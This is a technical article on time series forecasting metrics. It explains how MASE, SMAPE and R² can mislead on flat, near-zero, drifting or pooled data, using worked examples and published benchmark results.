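Scaling a metric does not change which forecast scores better on a given series. If the spare part's sales days fall at random, the average absolute change from one day to the next is 4.8 units. The zero forecast still scores better on MASE (0.83 against 1.00 for the forecast of 4), and the forecast of 4 still scores better on RMSSE (0.71 against 0.91).

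The same thing happens in practice with rainfall. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) tests pre-trained models of different sizes on daily data in which about 73% of days are dry. Forecasting zero rain every day gives a MASE of 0.6398, the same as the model with 46 million parameters. MASE barely changes across a 35-fold range of model sizes, because every model's median forecast is zero on most days.

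#### Flat and short training histories

If all training values are equal, q is zero and MASE is undefined. If they are nearly equal, q is tiny and MASE becomes very large. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) met this problem in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* when they compared thirteen forecasting models on electricity data from Denmark. One of the 47 series recorded hydroelectric generation in an area that has none. It raised the average MASE of two neural networks to the order of a million, but the models' average ranks led to the same conclusion with or without it. They now drop any series with fewer than three distinct values in its input window.

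*This Time is Different* (2025) introduces a benchmark of monitoring data from computer systems, where many series stay constant apart from rare spikes. It scores the most extreme of these series separately. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) records an undefined MASE as undefined instead of substituting a number. Both choices are defensible, but under either one a model's average covers fewer series than the dataset contains.

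Short histories are also risky. A product with 14 days of sales and a weekly season leaves only seven differences to estimate q from, and two quiet weeks can make q very small. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, warn that the resulting outliers can dominate an average over series. Some tests of pre-trained models use short histories by design. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) computes q from the 520 values that each model receives as input, so q changes from one forecast origin to the next.

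#### One step in the denominator, many in the forecast

A MASE above 1 means the model is worse than a naive forecast only if the model also forecasts one step ahead, or one season ahead in the seasonal version, but it is often read that way at any horizon. On a random walk, no forecast can beat the naive one, but its typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, so with m = 1 its expected MASE averages about 6.6 over horizons 1 to 96.

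*Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives MASE scores for the seasonal naive forecast and for N-HiTS, a neural network, on series from the M4 competition. The last column is the N-HiTS score divided by the seasonal naive score.

| M4 series | Seasonal naive | N-HiTS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 4.56 | 3.26 | 0.72 |
| Daily | 3.21 | 3.16 | 0.99 |
| Hourly | 1.22 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

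The network beats the baseline on all three groups, although its MASE is below 1 only on the hourly series. It improves on the baseline by 28% on the yearly series and by about 1% on the daily series, even though its MASE is almost the same on both.

One remedy is to compute q from naive forecasts with the same horizon as the test, which Hewamalage and colleagues consider sound but complicated. A more common remedy is to divide the model's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same test, as *It's TIME* (2026) does before it averages over tasks. For a single series, q cancels out and the ratio is RelMAE, which again depends on how well the baseline did in the test period.

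#### Changes of level after training

MASE works well on series with a steady trend because q is based on differences between values, not the values themselves. It can mislead when a series changes suddenly after training. Suppose series B, which has a q of 2, jumps from a level of 10 to a level of 100 and its daily changes grow tenfold. A model that adapts and misses by 10 has a MASE of 5, even if the naive forecast now misses by 20. In an average across series, this good result counts as a failure.

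Exchange rates show a milder form of this. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test on the 14 steps after 1 January 2026, with m = 7, the seasonal naive forecast has a MASE of 2.4 and all thirteen methods score between 2.39 and 3.23. The test horizon is longer than m, but that explains only part of these high scores, since the seasonal naive forecast would average a MASE of about 1.2 on a pure random walk. The currencies presumably also moved more in those weeks than their past average.

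#### Averages and definitions

A MASE for a whole dataset is an arithmetic mean of ratios, and Davydenko and Fildes show that this favours the baseline. If a model halves the baseline's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios 0.5 and 2 average 1.25, as if the model were worse overall. They recommend a geometric mean of relative MAEs:

AvgRelMAE = (r₁^n₁ · r₂^n₂ · …)^(1/(n₁ + n₂ + …))

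where rᵢ is the RelMAE on series i and nᵢ is the number of forecasts for it. The ratios 0.5 and 2 then average exactly 1. The choice of baseline also stops affecting the ranking. In the example of series A and B, model 1's score is √(500 · 1 / (480 · 5)) = 0.46 times model 2's, whatever the naive errors are. The weakness is at the other end: one series with an error of almost zero can pull the whole product down and hide poor results on the rest.

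Davydenko and Fildes applied several of these measures to 4,779 monthly demand forecasts that managers at a European maker of household products had adjusted by hand. By AvgRelMAE, the adjustments reduced the error by 10%. MASE also improved, from 0.96 to 0.90. MAE divided by average demand got slightly worse, from 0.36 to 0.37, but with 5% trimming of extreme values it improved from 0.33 to 0.31.

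Papers also use the name MASE for different quantities. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) computes the denominator from the step-to-step changes in the forecast window rather than in the training data. For the canteen, those changes are 4, 6, 4 and 6 lunches, so the denominator is 5 and the same forecasts score 0.40 instead of 0.53. Mixing denominators within one comparison can reverse its result, as happened in a first analysis for *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026).

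### When plain RMSE and MAE are the right choice

On a single series with a single test period, MAE, standardised MAE, WAPE, RelMAE and MASE all rank the models in the same order, because the scaled metrics only divide MAE by a constant. The same holds for RMSE, NRMSE and RMSSE. Plain MAE or RMSE is then the better choice, because a manager can understand an average miss of 2 lunches and there is no denominator to cause problems. Hewamalage and colleagues also recommend the plain metrics for several series if they are all on the same scale. Hourly temperatures at neighbouring weather stations would meet this condition.

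When series share a unit but differ in size, the choice of metric depends on the purpose of the forecasts. If A and B are the sales of two products in dollars, and each dollar of error costs the firm the same, pooled MAE correctly ranks model 2 first, because its error is 20 dollars lower on A and only 4 dollars higher on B. A ratio to a baseline would hide that difference, since it treats a reduction in error from 40 to 20 like one from 10 to 5. If the firm instead wants a method that will work on its next product, whatever the size, a scaled error is the better choice. Where the units differ, as with the temperature, humidity and wind speed in the Weather dataset, pooled MAE in the original units adds degrees to metres per second and has no useful meaning.

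## SMAPE when values are close to zero

SMAPE divides each error by the average size of the actual value and the forecast, so unlike MASE, it needs no training history or baseline. But when the actual value and the forecast are both close to zero, so is the divisor, and a negligible error can add as much to the score as a serious one.

### From MAPE to SMAPE

SMAPE grew out of the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides by the actual value alone:

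MAPE = (100/n) Σ |y − ŷ| / |y|

MAPE is undefined if any actual value is zero. In *Foundation or Formula?*, every simulated series from the intermittent process contains a zero, so the paper has no MAPE results for that process. MAPE also favours low forecasts. If sales cannot be negative, a forecast that is too low has a percentage error of at most 100%, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit. Suppose sales are equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150 units. Always forecasting 50 gives an average MAPE of 39%, compared with 44% for always forecasting the median, 100.

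Armstrong pointed out this bias in a 1985 book and proposed an "adjusted MAPE", which divides by the average of the actual value and the forecast. Makridakis proposed nearly the same formula in 1993 and called it the symmetric MAPE. In his example, MAPE is 33% when the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, but 50% when the two are swapped. SMAPE is 40% in both cases. It also removes the incentive to forecast low in the sales example, where a forecast of 100 has an average SMAPE of 36%, compared with 56% for a forecast of 50.

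MAPE was the main metric of the first M competition. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017), MAPE was still the main metric in M2, and SMAPE replaced it in M3. By then several versions of the SMAPE formula existed. The statistician Rob Hyndman compares them in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, and finds that most of their inventors got the range wrong. The last column of the table gives each version's result for an actual value of 3 and a forecast of −5.

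| Version | One term of the average | Claimed range | True range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985) | 200·\|y − ŷ\| / (y + ŷ) | 0 to 200 | −∞ to ∞ | −800 |
| Flores (1986) | 100·\|y − ŷ\| / (y + ŷ) | up to 100 | −∞ to ∞ | −400 |
| Makridakis (1993) | 200·\|y − ŷ\| / \|y + ŷ\| | not given | 0 to ∞ | 800 |
| M3 competition (2000) | 200·\|y − ŷ\| / (y + ŷ) | −200 to 200 | −∞ to ∞ | −800 |
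| Chen and Yang (2004) | 2·\|y − ŷ\| / (\|y\| + \|ŷ\|) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 |

If no value or forecast is negative, the versions of SMAPE differ only by a constant factor. Hewamalage and colleagues attribute the missing absolute values in the M3 formula to the M3 series all being positive. But some submitted forecasts were negative, and Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 results with any of the definitions. The winning Theta method scores 12.76% with Chen and Yang's denominator, now the usual one, instead of the published 13.01%.

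The different versions of SMAPE still cause confusion. On a forum for the statistics software SAS, a user called Edoedoedo asked how SMAPE could be 719.77 when it should not exceed 200. The 1985 and 1993 versions can produce such a value, but the 2004 version cannot.

Versions with the right denominator also differ in scale. *Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025), which grades language models' answers to questions about time, divides by the sum of the two absolute values instead of their average, so its scale ends at 100%. The version in the climate forecasting library climpred has a maximum of 1. The *SMAPE* page in the permetrics documentation lists four versions, with maxima of 200%, 2, 100% and 1. The canteen forecast that scores 8.3% on the 200% scale would score 0.083, 4.1% or 0.041 on the other three. A new model that scores 12% on the 100% scale is therefore no better than an older one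 with a published score of 24% on the 200% scale.

### The cost of a small error

The same error of 0.2 costs anything from 0.2% to 200%, depending on the actual value:

| Actual value | Forecast 0.2 too high | Forecast 0.2 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 18% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 200% |
| 0 | 200% | 200% |

If the actual value is exactly zero, the SMAPE term becomes 200·|ŷ| / |ŷ|, which is 200% for any forecast except zero, so forecasts of 0.001 and 1,000 get the same score. The term also reaches its maximum of 200% whenever the forecast and the actual value have opposite signs, because |y − ŷ| then equals |y| + |ŷ|. If a firm makes a profit of one dollar, forecasts of a one-dollar loss and a million-dollar loss both score 200%.

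Many papers nevertheless use SMAPE because their data come close to zero. *Revisiting Day-ahead Electricity Price* (2024) describes it as more stable than MAPE for such values, which is partly true. Suppose electricity costs €0.50 per megawatt-hour and the forecast was €3. MAPE is 500% and SMAPE is 143%. At a price of €50, the same miss of €2.50 gives a MAPE of 5% and a SMAPE of 4.9%. The cheap hour therefore has 100 times the weight of the normal hour under MAPE and 29 times under SMAPE. SMAPE's upper bound limits the effect of each cheap hour, but the average still depends mostly on the hours when prices are lowest.

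For series with many zeros, SMAPE can favour a forecast of zero even more strongly than MAE does. If the share of zeros is p, a zero forecast has an expected SMAPE of 200·(1 − p)%, while any other forecast has at least 200·p% from the zeros alone. Zero is therefore the best forecast whenever p is above one half, and it can also be the best when p is lower. For example, if a part sells 0 units on 40% of days, 1 unit on 30% and 20 units on 30%, the median is 1 and the mean is 6.3. A zero forecast has an expected SMAPE of 120%, while the best non-zero forecasts, 1 and 20, both have 134%.

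Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, adds that when the actual values are counts, the forecast with the lowest expected SMAPE is always a whole number. If average demand is 0.4 units a day, forecasting 0.4 therefore can't give the best expected score, even though a stock planner needs that average.

### A solar plant at night

Suppose a solar plant produces 50 kilowatts in each of 12 daylight hours and nothing in the 12 hours of night. A model forecasts 55 kilowatts for half of the daylight hours and 45 for the other half, so its daytime SMAPE is 10%. At night it forecasts 0.01 kilowatts, a negligible error in practice, but each night hour has a SMAPE of 200%. The SMAPE for the whole day is (12 × 10 + 12 × 200)/24 = 105%.

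Setting the night forecasts to zero turns the SMAPE term for every night hour into 0/0, so the score depends on how the code handles 0/0. If the code counts it as an error of 0%, SMAPE falls to 5%. If it skips those hours, SMAPE is 10%, the average over daylight hours only. MAE barely changes, from 2.505 to 2.500 kilowatts.

A much less accurate model can have a lower SMAPE. If another model forecasts 30 kilowatts by day and exactly zero at night, its MAE is 10 kilowatts, about four times that of the unclipped model. But its SMAPE is 50% by day and, if 0/0 counts as 0%, 25% overall. The unclipped model's overall SMAPE is 105%.

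Skipping the 0/0 cases also means that each model is averaged over its own set of hours. If the clipped model outputs 0.01 in a single night hour, its average covers 13 hours instead of 12 and rises from 10% to 25%. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting drug sales, calls for an explicit convention for these cases. It also reports how many results an undefined denominator affects and does not replace them with an arbitrary constant. Without such a note in a results table, readers cannot tell whether a difference between 5% and 10% comes from the forecasts or from the convention.

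### Where zero lies

Like WAPE, SMAPE depends on where the measurement scale has its zero. If the actual temperature is 1 °C and the forecast is 2 °C, SMAPE is 67%. The same forecast gives 5.2% in Fahrenheit and 0.4% in kelvin. Percentage errors are meaningful only for ratio-scaled data, where zero means none of the quantity, as with sales or rainfall. Armstrong and Collopy noted this restriction for MAPE in 1992.

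Standardising a series moves its zero to the training mean, so ordinary values become values close to zero. Take a channel with a training mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10:

| | Actual | Forecast | SMAPE, original units | SMAPE, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the average | 51 | 49 | 4% | 200% |
| At a peak | 80 | 70 | 13% | 40% |

In the original units, the miss of 10 at the peak adds more to SMAPE than the miss of 2 near the average. After standardising, the small miss adds five times as much as the large one, because 51 and 49 have become 0.1 and −0.1.

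SMAPE can also change which forecast ranks best. If a standardised value is equally likely to be 1 or −1, a forecast of 0 has the lowest possible RMSE but always has a SMAPE of 200%. A forecast of 1 scores either 0% or 200%, an average of 100%, so SMAPE favours guessing one side over forecasting the mean. Hewamalage and colleagues report that they regularly see papers at leading machine-learning venues apply MAPE to values between −1 and 1, and switching to SMAPE would not solve that problem.

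Data that record changes have the same problem even without standardising. *Forecasting Labor Markets with LSTNet* (2025) predicts employment changes in different industries, which often fluctuate around zero. It replaces MAPE, which gave very large errors for forecasts that looked good on a plot, with SMAPE, which it describes as its most interpretable metric. If employment in an industry falls by 100 jobs, however, forecasts of a gain of 100 and a gain of 100,000 both have a SMAPE of 200%. The 200% bound limits the size of the errors, but values near zero still distort them.

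### The asymmetry of the symmetric metric

SMAPE is symmetric in the sense that swapping the actual value and the forecast leaves it unchanged. It still penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. For an actual value of 100, a forecast of 150 gives an SMAPE of 200 × 50/250 = 40%, and a forecast of 50 gives 200 × 50/150 = 67%. MAPE is 50% for both. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) made this objection in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, a year before the organisers of the M3 competition published their results using SMAPE.

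*A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* concludes that SMAPE is significantly biased towards large forecasts. The forecast is part of the divisor, so an error of the same size scores lower when the forecast is too high than when it is too low. If one model is always 20% too high and another always 20% too low, their MAE and MAPE are identical, but their SMAPE scores are 18% and 22% respectively. In a results table, that gap would look like a real difference in accuracy.

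Whether this is a flaw depends on what counts as an equal error. If a forecast is k times the actual value, its cost is

200·|k − 1| / (k + 1)

which is the same for k and 1/k. Forecasting double the actual value and forecasting half of it both cost 67%. For small errors the cost is close to 100·|ln(ŷ/y)|, whose expected value is lowest at the median. SMAPE therefore does not push a forecaster far above the median as long as outcomes vary little compared with their level. Hewamalage and colleagues expect it to favour slightly high forecasts, which may suit a business where running out of stock costs more than overstocking. Hyndman considers the whole debate about symmetry of little use, since the right treatment of high and low forecasts depends on the problem.

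### The case for SMAPE

*How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, by Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, gives SMAPE a theoretical basis by deriving it from the idea of a relative error. SMAPE also has the practical advantage of being unit-free. Unlike MASE, it adjusts to changes in a series' level, because it scales the error separately at each time step. It is also defined on a constant series, such as one that stays at 10, where MASE divides by zero.

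SMAPE's upper bound of 200 is also useful. NeuroBench's *sMAPE* documentation gives it as the reason for choosing the metric. The benchmark includes forecasts of chaotic functions, where a model's predictions can diverge to infinity. Such a failure would make an average of MAE or RMSE infinite, but SMAPE counts it as 200, so the average over all series remains finite. However, SMAPE does not distinguish a bad forecast from a catastrophic one.

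The third advantage is comparability with M3 and M4. The M4 organisers ranked point forecasts by the overall weighted average (OWA), as the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page records:

OWA = ½ · (SMAPE / SMAPE of Naive2 + MASE / MASE of Naive2)

Naive2 is the naive forecast applied to seasonally adjusted data, and each metric is first averaged over all series. An OWA below 1 means the method beat Naive2 overall. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) cite a correlation of about 0.90 between SMAPE and MASE, but note that the two can still rank methods differently. In M3, for example, ForecastPro has a lower SMAPE than ForecastX (13.06% against 13.09%) but a higher MASE (1.47 against 1.42).

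*Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that the M4 organisers excluded negative, zero and near-zero values, which is part of the reason SMAPE worked there. A good record in M4 is therefore no evidence that SMAPE suits solar output, intermittent sales or standardised transformer loads. Comparison with M3 doesn't require SMAPE either. Hyndman points out that the submitted M3 forecasts are available in an R package, so anyone can score them by another metric.

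### Testing the repairs

The simplest fix is to add a tiny constant ε to the denominator, as *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* does. This turns 0/0 into 0 but changes almost nothing else, so the solar model that outputs 0.01 kilowatts at night still has a SMAPE of about 105%.

Suilin proposed a larger correction in 2017, which puts a floor under the denominator:

200·|y − ŷ| / max(|y| + |ŷ| + ε, 0.5 + ε), with ε = 0.1

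The denominator can then never fall below 0.6. In kilowatts this works well for the solar plant, since each night hour now costs 3.3% instead of 200%. But the floor is a fixed number, so the score depends on the unit:

| Metric | Night forecast of 0.01 kW | Night forecast of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| SMAPE, 0/0 counted as 0% | 105% | 5.0% |
| Floored SMAPE, data in watts | 104% | 5.0% |
| Floored SMAPE, data in kilowatts | 6.7% | 5.0% |
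| Floored SMAPE, data in megawatts | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| WAPE | 10.0% | 10.0% |

In watts, the floor on the denominator is too low to help. In megawatts, all the values are below the floor, so every error has the same divisor and the metric is MAE multiplied by a constant. Hewamalage and colleagues also argue that no single floor can suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1. They add that the floored version has no theoretical foundation and that the asymmetry remains above the floor.

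Some papers use a modified SMAPE, sometimes alongside the ordinary version. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) uses Suilin's formula for its electricity and web traffic datasets, which contain zeros, and ordinary SMAPE for the rest. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) replaces the denominator, with ε set to 0.1, because values near zero made SMAPE unstable. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting percentages are not comparable with ordinary SMAPE scores.

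In *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, Smyl (2025) proposes a newer metric for series that can have large values as well as many zeros. It assumes that actual values and forecasts are never negative, so it can't be used for standardised data or employment changes. Hewamalage and colleagues use the same abbreviation, msMAPE, for Suilin's formula, so a column with that heading can now refer to either metric. The forecasting journal Foresight published the proposal with a reply by Kolassa, who called for simulations to learn how any error metric behaves in different situations.

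WAPE is a simpler solution for the solar plant, because the night forecasts barely affect its score and it needs no threshold. It does not help with standardised data, which have no meaningful zero, but MAE is already on a common scale there.

Kolassa concludes that SMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that nobody should use it. Hyndman prefers MAPE where it makes sense and MASE otherwise. "Dangerous" fits every example above with values near zero. "Unnecessary" is more debatable for sales or electricity demand far above zero, because there MAPE favors forecasts below the median and SMAPE largely does not. But on a single series, the median forecast also minimizes expected MAE and MASE, however close the values are to zero, so a SMAPE column adds little to a table that already includes one of them.

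## R² on series that trend or drift

Adding 100 to every actual value and every forecast changes SMAPE but not R². R² depends on how widely the actual values spread during the test, because it compares a model with a constant forecast at their mean. Forecasters don't know that mean in advance, and it is a poor forecast for a series that trends or drifts, which can spend most of the test far from it. A model can therefore have a high R² on such a series merely because its forecasts stay close to the latest value.

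### The link between R² and RMSE

Write V for the average squared deviation of the actual values from their mean, V = (1/n) Σ (y − ȳ)². Dividing both sums in the formula for R² by n gives

R² = 1 − RMSE² / V

V depends only on the actual values, so it is the same for every model on a given test set. The model with the lowest RMSE therefore always has the highest R², as Chicco et al. (2021) point out in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*. Ranking first on both metrics counts as a single win.

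RMSE and R² rank models the same way on a single test set, but their averages over several test sets can disagree. This is because R² is 1 − RMSE²/V, where V is the variance of the actual values, and V differs between test sets. Suppose V is 100 on one dataset and 1 on another. A model with RMSEs of 4.5 and 0.7 has an average RMSE of 2.6 and an average R² of 0.65. A model with RMSEs of 5 and 0.45 has a worse average RMSE, 2.7, but a better average R², 0.77.

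### The naive forecast on a random walk

When the naive forecast predicts a random walk one step ahead, n times in a row, each error is the walk's latest step. If the steps have a mean of zero and a variance of σ², the expected squared error is σ².

To find the expected value of V, note that the average squared deviation from the mean is half the average squared difference over all pairs of values:

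V = (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)²

Two values that lie k steps apart differ by the sum of k independent steps, so their expected squared difference is kσ². The distances |i − j| over all pairs add up to n(n² − 1)/3, which gives

E(V) = σ² (n² − 1) / 6n ≈ nσ²/6

Dividing the expected squared error by the expected spread gives

R² ≈ 1 − 6/n

For 600 steps, the naive forecast's R² is 0.99. A model with a 5% higher RMSE has 1.05² = 1.1025 times the squared error, so its R² is still about 0.989. Even a model with twice the naive forecast's RMSE reaches 0.96.

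The formula divides one expected value by another, and the R² of a single series varies around the result because some walks wander far from their start while others keep returning to it. For long walks, V/(nσ²) follows the distribution used in the Cramér–von Mises test. Over 600 steps, the naive forecast therefore has a median R² of about 0.986, and its R² is between about 0.95 and 0.996 on nine walks out of ten.

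The result also depends on the length of the test period and the forecast horizon. The table shows results for the same naive rule on the same kind of random walk.

| Test | Expected squared error | Expected V | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 forecasts, one step ahead | σ² | 100σ² | 0.99 |
| 60 forecasts, one step ahead | σ² | 10σ² | 0.90 |
| 600 forecasts, ten steps ahead | 10σ² | 100σ² | 0.90 |
| 600 steps forecast from one fixed origin | 300σ² | 100σ² | −2 |

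In the last row, the forecast h steps ahead has an expected squared error of hσ², which averages about 300σ² over the 600 horizons. The naive forecast is the best possible on a random walk, yet its R² is −2. The R² is negative because it compares the forecast with the mean of the test period, which depends on future values that no forecaster knows at the origin.

Currency rates behave much like random walks. If the rates in the Exchange dataset were exact random walks, the naive forecast would have an R² of about 0.996 one day ahead and about 0.81 over horizons of 1 to 96 days, given the dataset's test period of roughly 1,500 days.

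A steady trend has the same effect. If a series rises evenly from 0 to 100 during the test, V is about 833. A forecast that is always 10 too low then has an R² of 1 − 100/833 = 0.88, whether the series takes one step or a hundred steps to grow by 10.

Even a series with a stable mean can show the inflation. If neighbouring values have a correlation of ρ, the expected squared change from one step to the next is 2V(1 − ρ), so the R² of the naive forecast one step ahead is

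R² ≈ 2ρ − 1

A correlation of 0.95 gives an R² of 0.90. Hewamalage and colleagues say that stock prices, wind power and wind speed are close to random walks, and that complex models often improve on the naive forecast for these series by only a few percent.

### Forecasts of the S&P 500

A published case from finance closely matches the formula. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) tests forecasts of the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025. The models use the latest closing level and eight other inputs, such as unemployment, the federal funds rate and an index of expected market volatility.

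Sitaula and Opitz compared the naive forecast with five linear regressions and 24 configurations of recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step. The networks were either plain RNNs or LSTMs, a variant with a longer memory. They trained each configuration 30 times and averaged the results. They report the correlation coefficient R between forecasts and actual values. The last column gives the square of R.

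| Forecast | RMSE (index points) | R | R squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | **53.16** | **0.9973** | **0.9946** |
| Best network (three-layer RNN) | 53.97 | 0.9972 | 0.9944 |
| Best linear regression (Lasso) | 54.63 | 0.9971 | 0.9942 |
| Worst network (one-layer RNN, 150 units) | 58.79 | 0.9967 | 0.9934 |

No model had a lower average RMSE than the naive forecast. For a random walk tested over 966 steps, the formula 1 − 6/n gives an R² of 0.9938, close to the naive forecast's 0.9946 here.

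The worst network's RMSE is 11% higher than the naive forecast's, but its R is only 0.0006 lower. A paper that presented only this network, with a squared correlation above 0.99 and a plot in which its forecasts follow the index, could easily make the network look successful. Sitaula and Opitz conclude that R is of little use for distinguishing models on series like this one, and they rely on RMSE and MAPE.

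### Pooling several series or periods

R² also rises when a researcher pools test data that lie at different levels. Suppose one series stays flat at 10 and another at 1,000, both with noise that has a standard deviation of 5. Forecast each series by its own mean. The squared error is 25 on both, which equals V on both, so R² is 0 within each series. If a researcher puts all the values into one calculation, their common mean is 505 and V is 495² + 25 = 245,050. The pooled R² is

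1 − 25/245,050 = 0.9999

The high pooled R² shows only that the forecasts are much higher for a series at 1,000 than for one at 10. Even a model with an RMSE of 20, which has an R² of −15 within each series, has a pooled R² of 0.998.

In general, the squared deviations in a pooled test set split into two sums, where ȳ_g is the mean of the series or period to which a value belongs:

Σ (y − ȳ)² = Σ (y − ȳ_g)² + Σ (ȳ_g − ȳ)²

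If the denominator contained only the first sum, the pooled R² would be a weighted average of the separate R² values. The second sum makes the denominator larger without adding any error, so the pooled R² can't be lower than the lowest separate value, but it can be higher than all of them.

Hydrologists use the same formula, under the name Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), to score models of river flow. In *The divide and measure nonconformity*, Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024) give an example of a model with an NSE of 0.77 in one period and 0.75 in a second period that includes a flood, but 0.80 over both together. They then used measurements from one American river gauge to construct simulated flows with chosen scores on low and high flows. The overall NSE exceeded the better of the two scores by the most when both were 0.5 and low flows made up 90% of the data. They note that this is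 not a small-sample problem, and that pooling different rivers raises the same issue as pooling periods.

To remove the effect, they replace V with the variance of a fixed reference period, such as the training data. The score for the whole series then always lies within the range of the scores for its parts. They compared the two versions year by year for a river in a dry region. The ordinary NSE was below zero in four of the years, and its overall value lay outside the range of its yearly values. The modified score's overall value lay within the range of its yearly values.

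When a forecasting paper reports MSE on standardised data, the errors are already scaled by the training variance, so 1 minus a channel's standardised MSE is its modified NSE. This score removes the effect of pooling but not of drift. On a random walk with a long training history, the training variance is also large, so the naive forecast still scores close to 1.

Standardising the channels does not stop drift from inflating an R² computed on pooled test data. Suppose two standardised channels have drifted to levels of −1 and 2 in the test data, each with a variance of 0.25. Forecasting each channel by its own test mean gives an R² of 0 per channel but 0.9 for the two pooled. The root relative squared error (RSE), which some forecasting papers report, has the same weakness. Hewamalage and colleagues define it using the mean of all test values across all series, so it equals √(1 − R²), where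 R² is the pooled value. Researchers who report a single R² for a dataset of 321 electricity clients should therefore state whether it is an average over clients or a pooled figure.

### Three quantities with one name

Papers use the name R² for the coefficient of determination on test data (the formula used so far), the squared correlation between forecasts and actual values, and the fit of a regression to its own training data. All three are equal for a linear regression with an intercept that is scored on the data it was fitted to, but they can differ widely on new data.

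#### The squared correlation

The squared correlation measures how closely the forecasts and actual values follow any straight line, so bias and scale don't affect it. The table shows the scores of three forecasts for a week when the canteen sold 20, 24, 30, 26 and 20 lunches.

| Forecast | Coefficient of determination | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 22, 23, 26, 27, 22 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
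| 10 lunches too high every day: 32, 33, 36, 37, 32 | −6.3 | 0.73 |
| Mirrored around 24: 26, 25, 22, 21, 26 | −1.25 | 0.73 |

The mirrored forecast predicts a quiet Wednesday when Wednesday is the busiest day, but it has the same squared correlation as the original. This is because squared correlation equals the highest coefficient of determination that the forecasts could reach after a linear correction a + bŷ, where a and b are fitted to the actual test values and b can be negative, as it is for the mirrored forecast. The squared correlation can therefore never be lower than the coefficient of determination of the uncorrected forecasts.

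Some forecasting papers report the unsquared correlation as CORR. Hewamalage and colleagues give an example where a model that overestimates heavily has a better CORR than one whose forecasts are much closer to the actual values. This matters little in the S&P 500 comparison, because the RMSE beside each R would reveal a large bias.

#### The fit to past data

An R² computed on a regression's training data measures how well the model describes the past. If the regression has an intercept, this R² cannot be negative, and it never falls when the researcher adds another explanatory variable. The adjusted R² includes a penalty for the number of variables, but it still measures fit to the training data rather than forecast accuracy.

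When series drift, a regression can have a high R² even if its variables are unrelated. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, regressed one random walk of 50 steps on one to five others, all generated independently. They ran 100 simulations for each number of explanatory variables and tested for a relationship at the 5% level, so a valid test would have found one in about 5% of runs.

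| Unrelated variables | Relationship "found", levels | Corrected R², levels | Relationship "found", changes | Corrected R², changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% | 0.004 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% | −0.007 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% | 0.012 |

The regressions on changes use the differences between consecutive values instead of the values themselves. For a random walk, these differences are pure noise, so the false relationships almost disappear.

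Unrelated series can produce a high R² even when they are not exact random walks. Two unrelated series of 20 values, in which each value is 90% of the previous one plus random noise, have an expected R² of 0.47, according to a formula that Granger and Newbold take from Kendall. They also cite Sheppard's regression of British consumption on the money stock and a category of spending for 1947 to 1962, which has a corrected R² of 0.99 for levels and −0.03 for changes.

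Granger and Newbold's warning sign is a high R² together with strongly correlated residuals, the errors the regression leaves. The usual check is the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is close to 2 if successive residuals are unrelated and close to 0 if each resembles the one before. In Sheppard's regression it was 0.59 for levels and 2.21 for changes. Granger and Newbold suggest building models on both levels and changes and interpreting the results together, and do not offer differencing as a universal cure.

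With one explanatory variable, the in-sample R² is the squared correlation between the two series. In the simulations, two unrelated random walks of 50 steps therefore have an average squared correlation of about a quarter. A forecast that drifts independently of the actual series can likewise have a respectable squared correlation with it over a short test period.

### The case for R²

Chicco et al. recommend R² as the standard metric for regression in every scientific field. One of their arguments is that a single RMSE or MAE means nothing unless the reader knows the scale of the data, while an R² of 0.8 indicates a very good model on any scale. R² also lets a reader compare a study that measures depression from 0 to 100 with one that measures it from 0 to 10.

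Their other argument is that R² detects bad models that score well on SMAPE. In one example, the actual values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and a model predicts 1 every time. SMAPE is 24% on the scale that ends at 200%, while R² is −0.35. In another, a model predicts the numbers from 1 to 100 perfectly except for ten, for which it predicts zero. SMAPE is the same whichever ten numbers it gets wrong. R² is 0.995 if they are the smallest and −0.10 if they are the largest.

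The second example shows a real weakness of SMAPE. The first is less clear, because 1 is the median of the seven values. R² is negative there because the mean minimizes squared error, which is also why the zero forecast for the spare part had the worst RMSE. Someone who needs the median would have no reason to prefer R².

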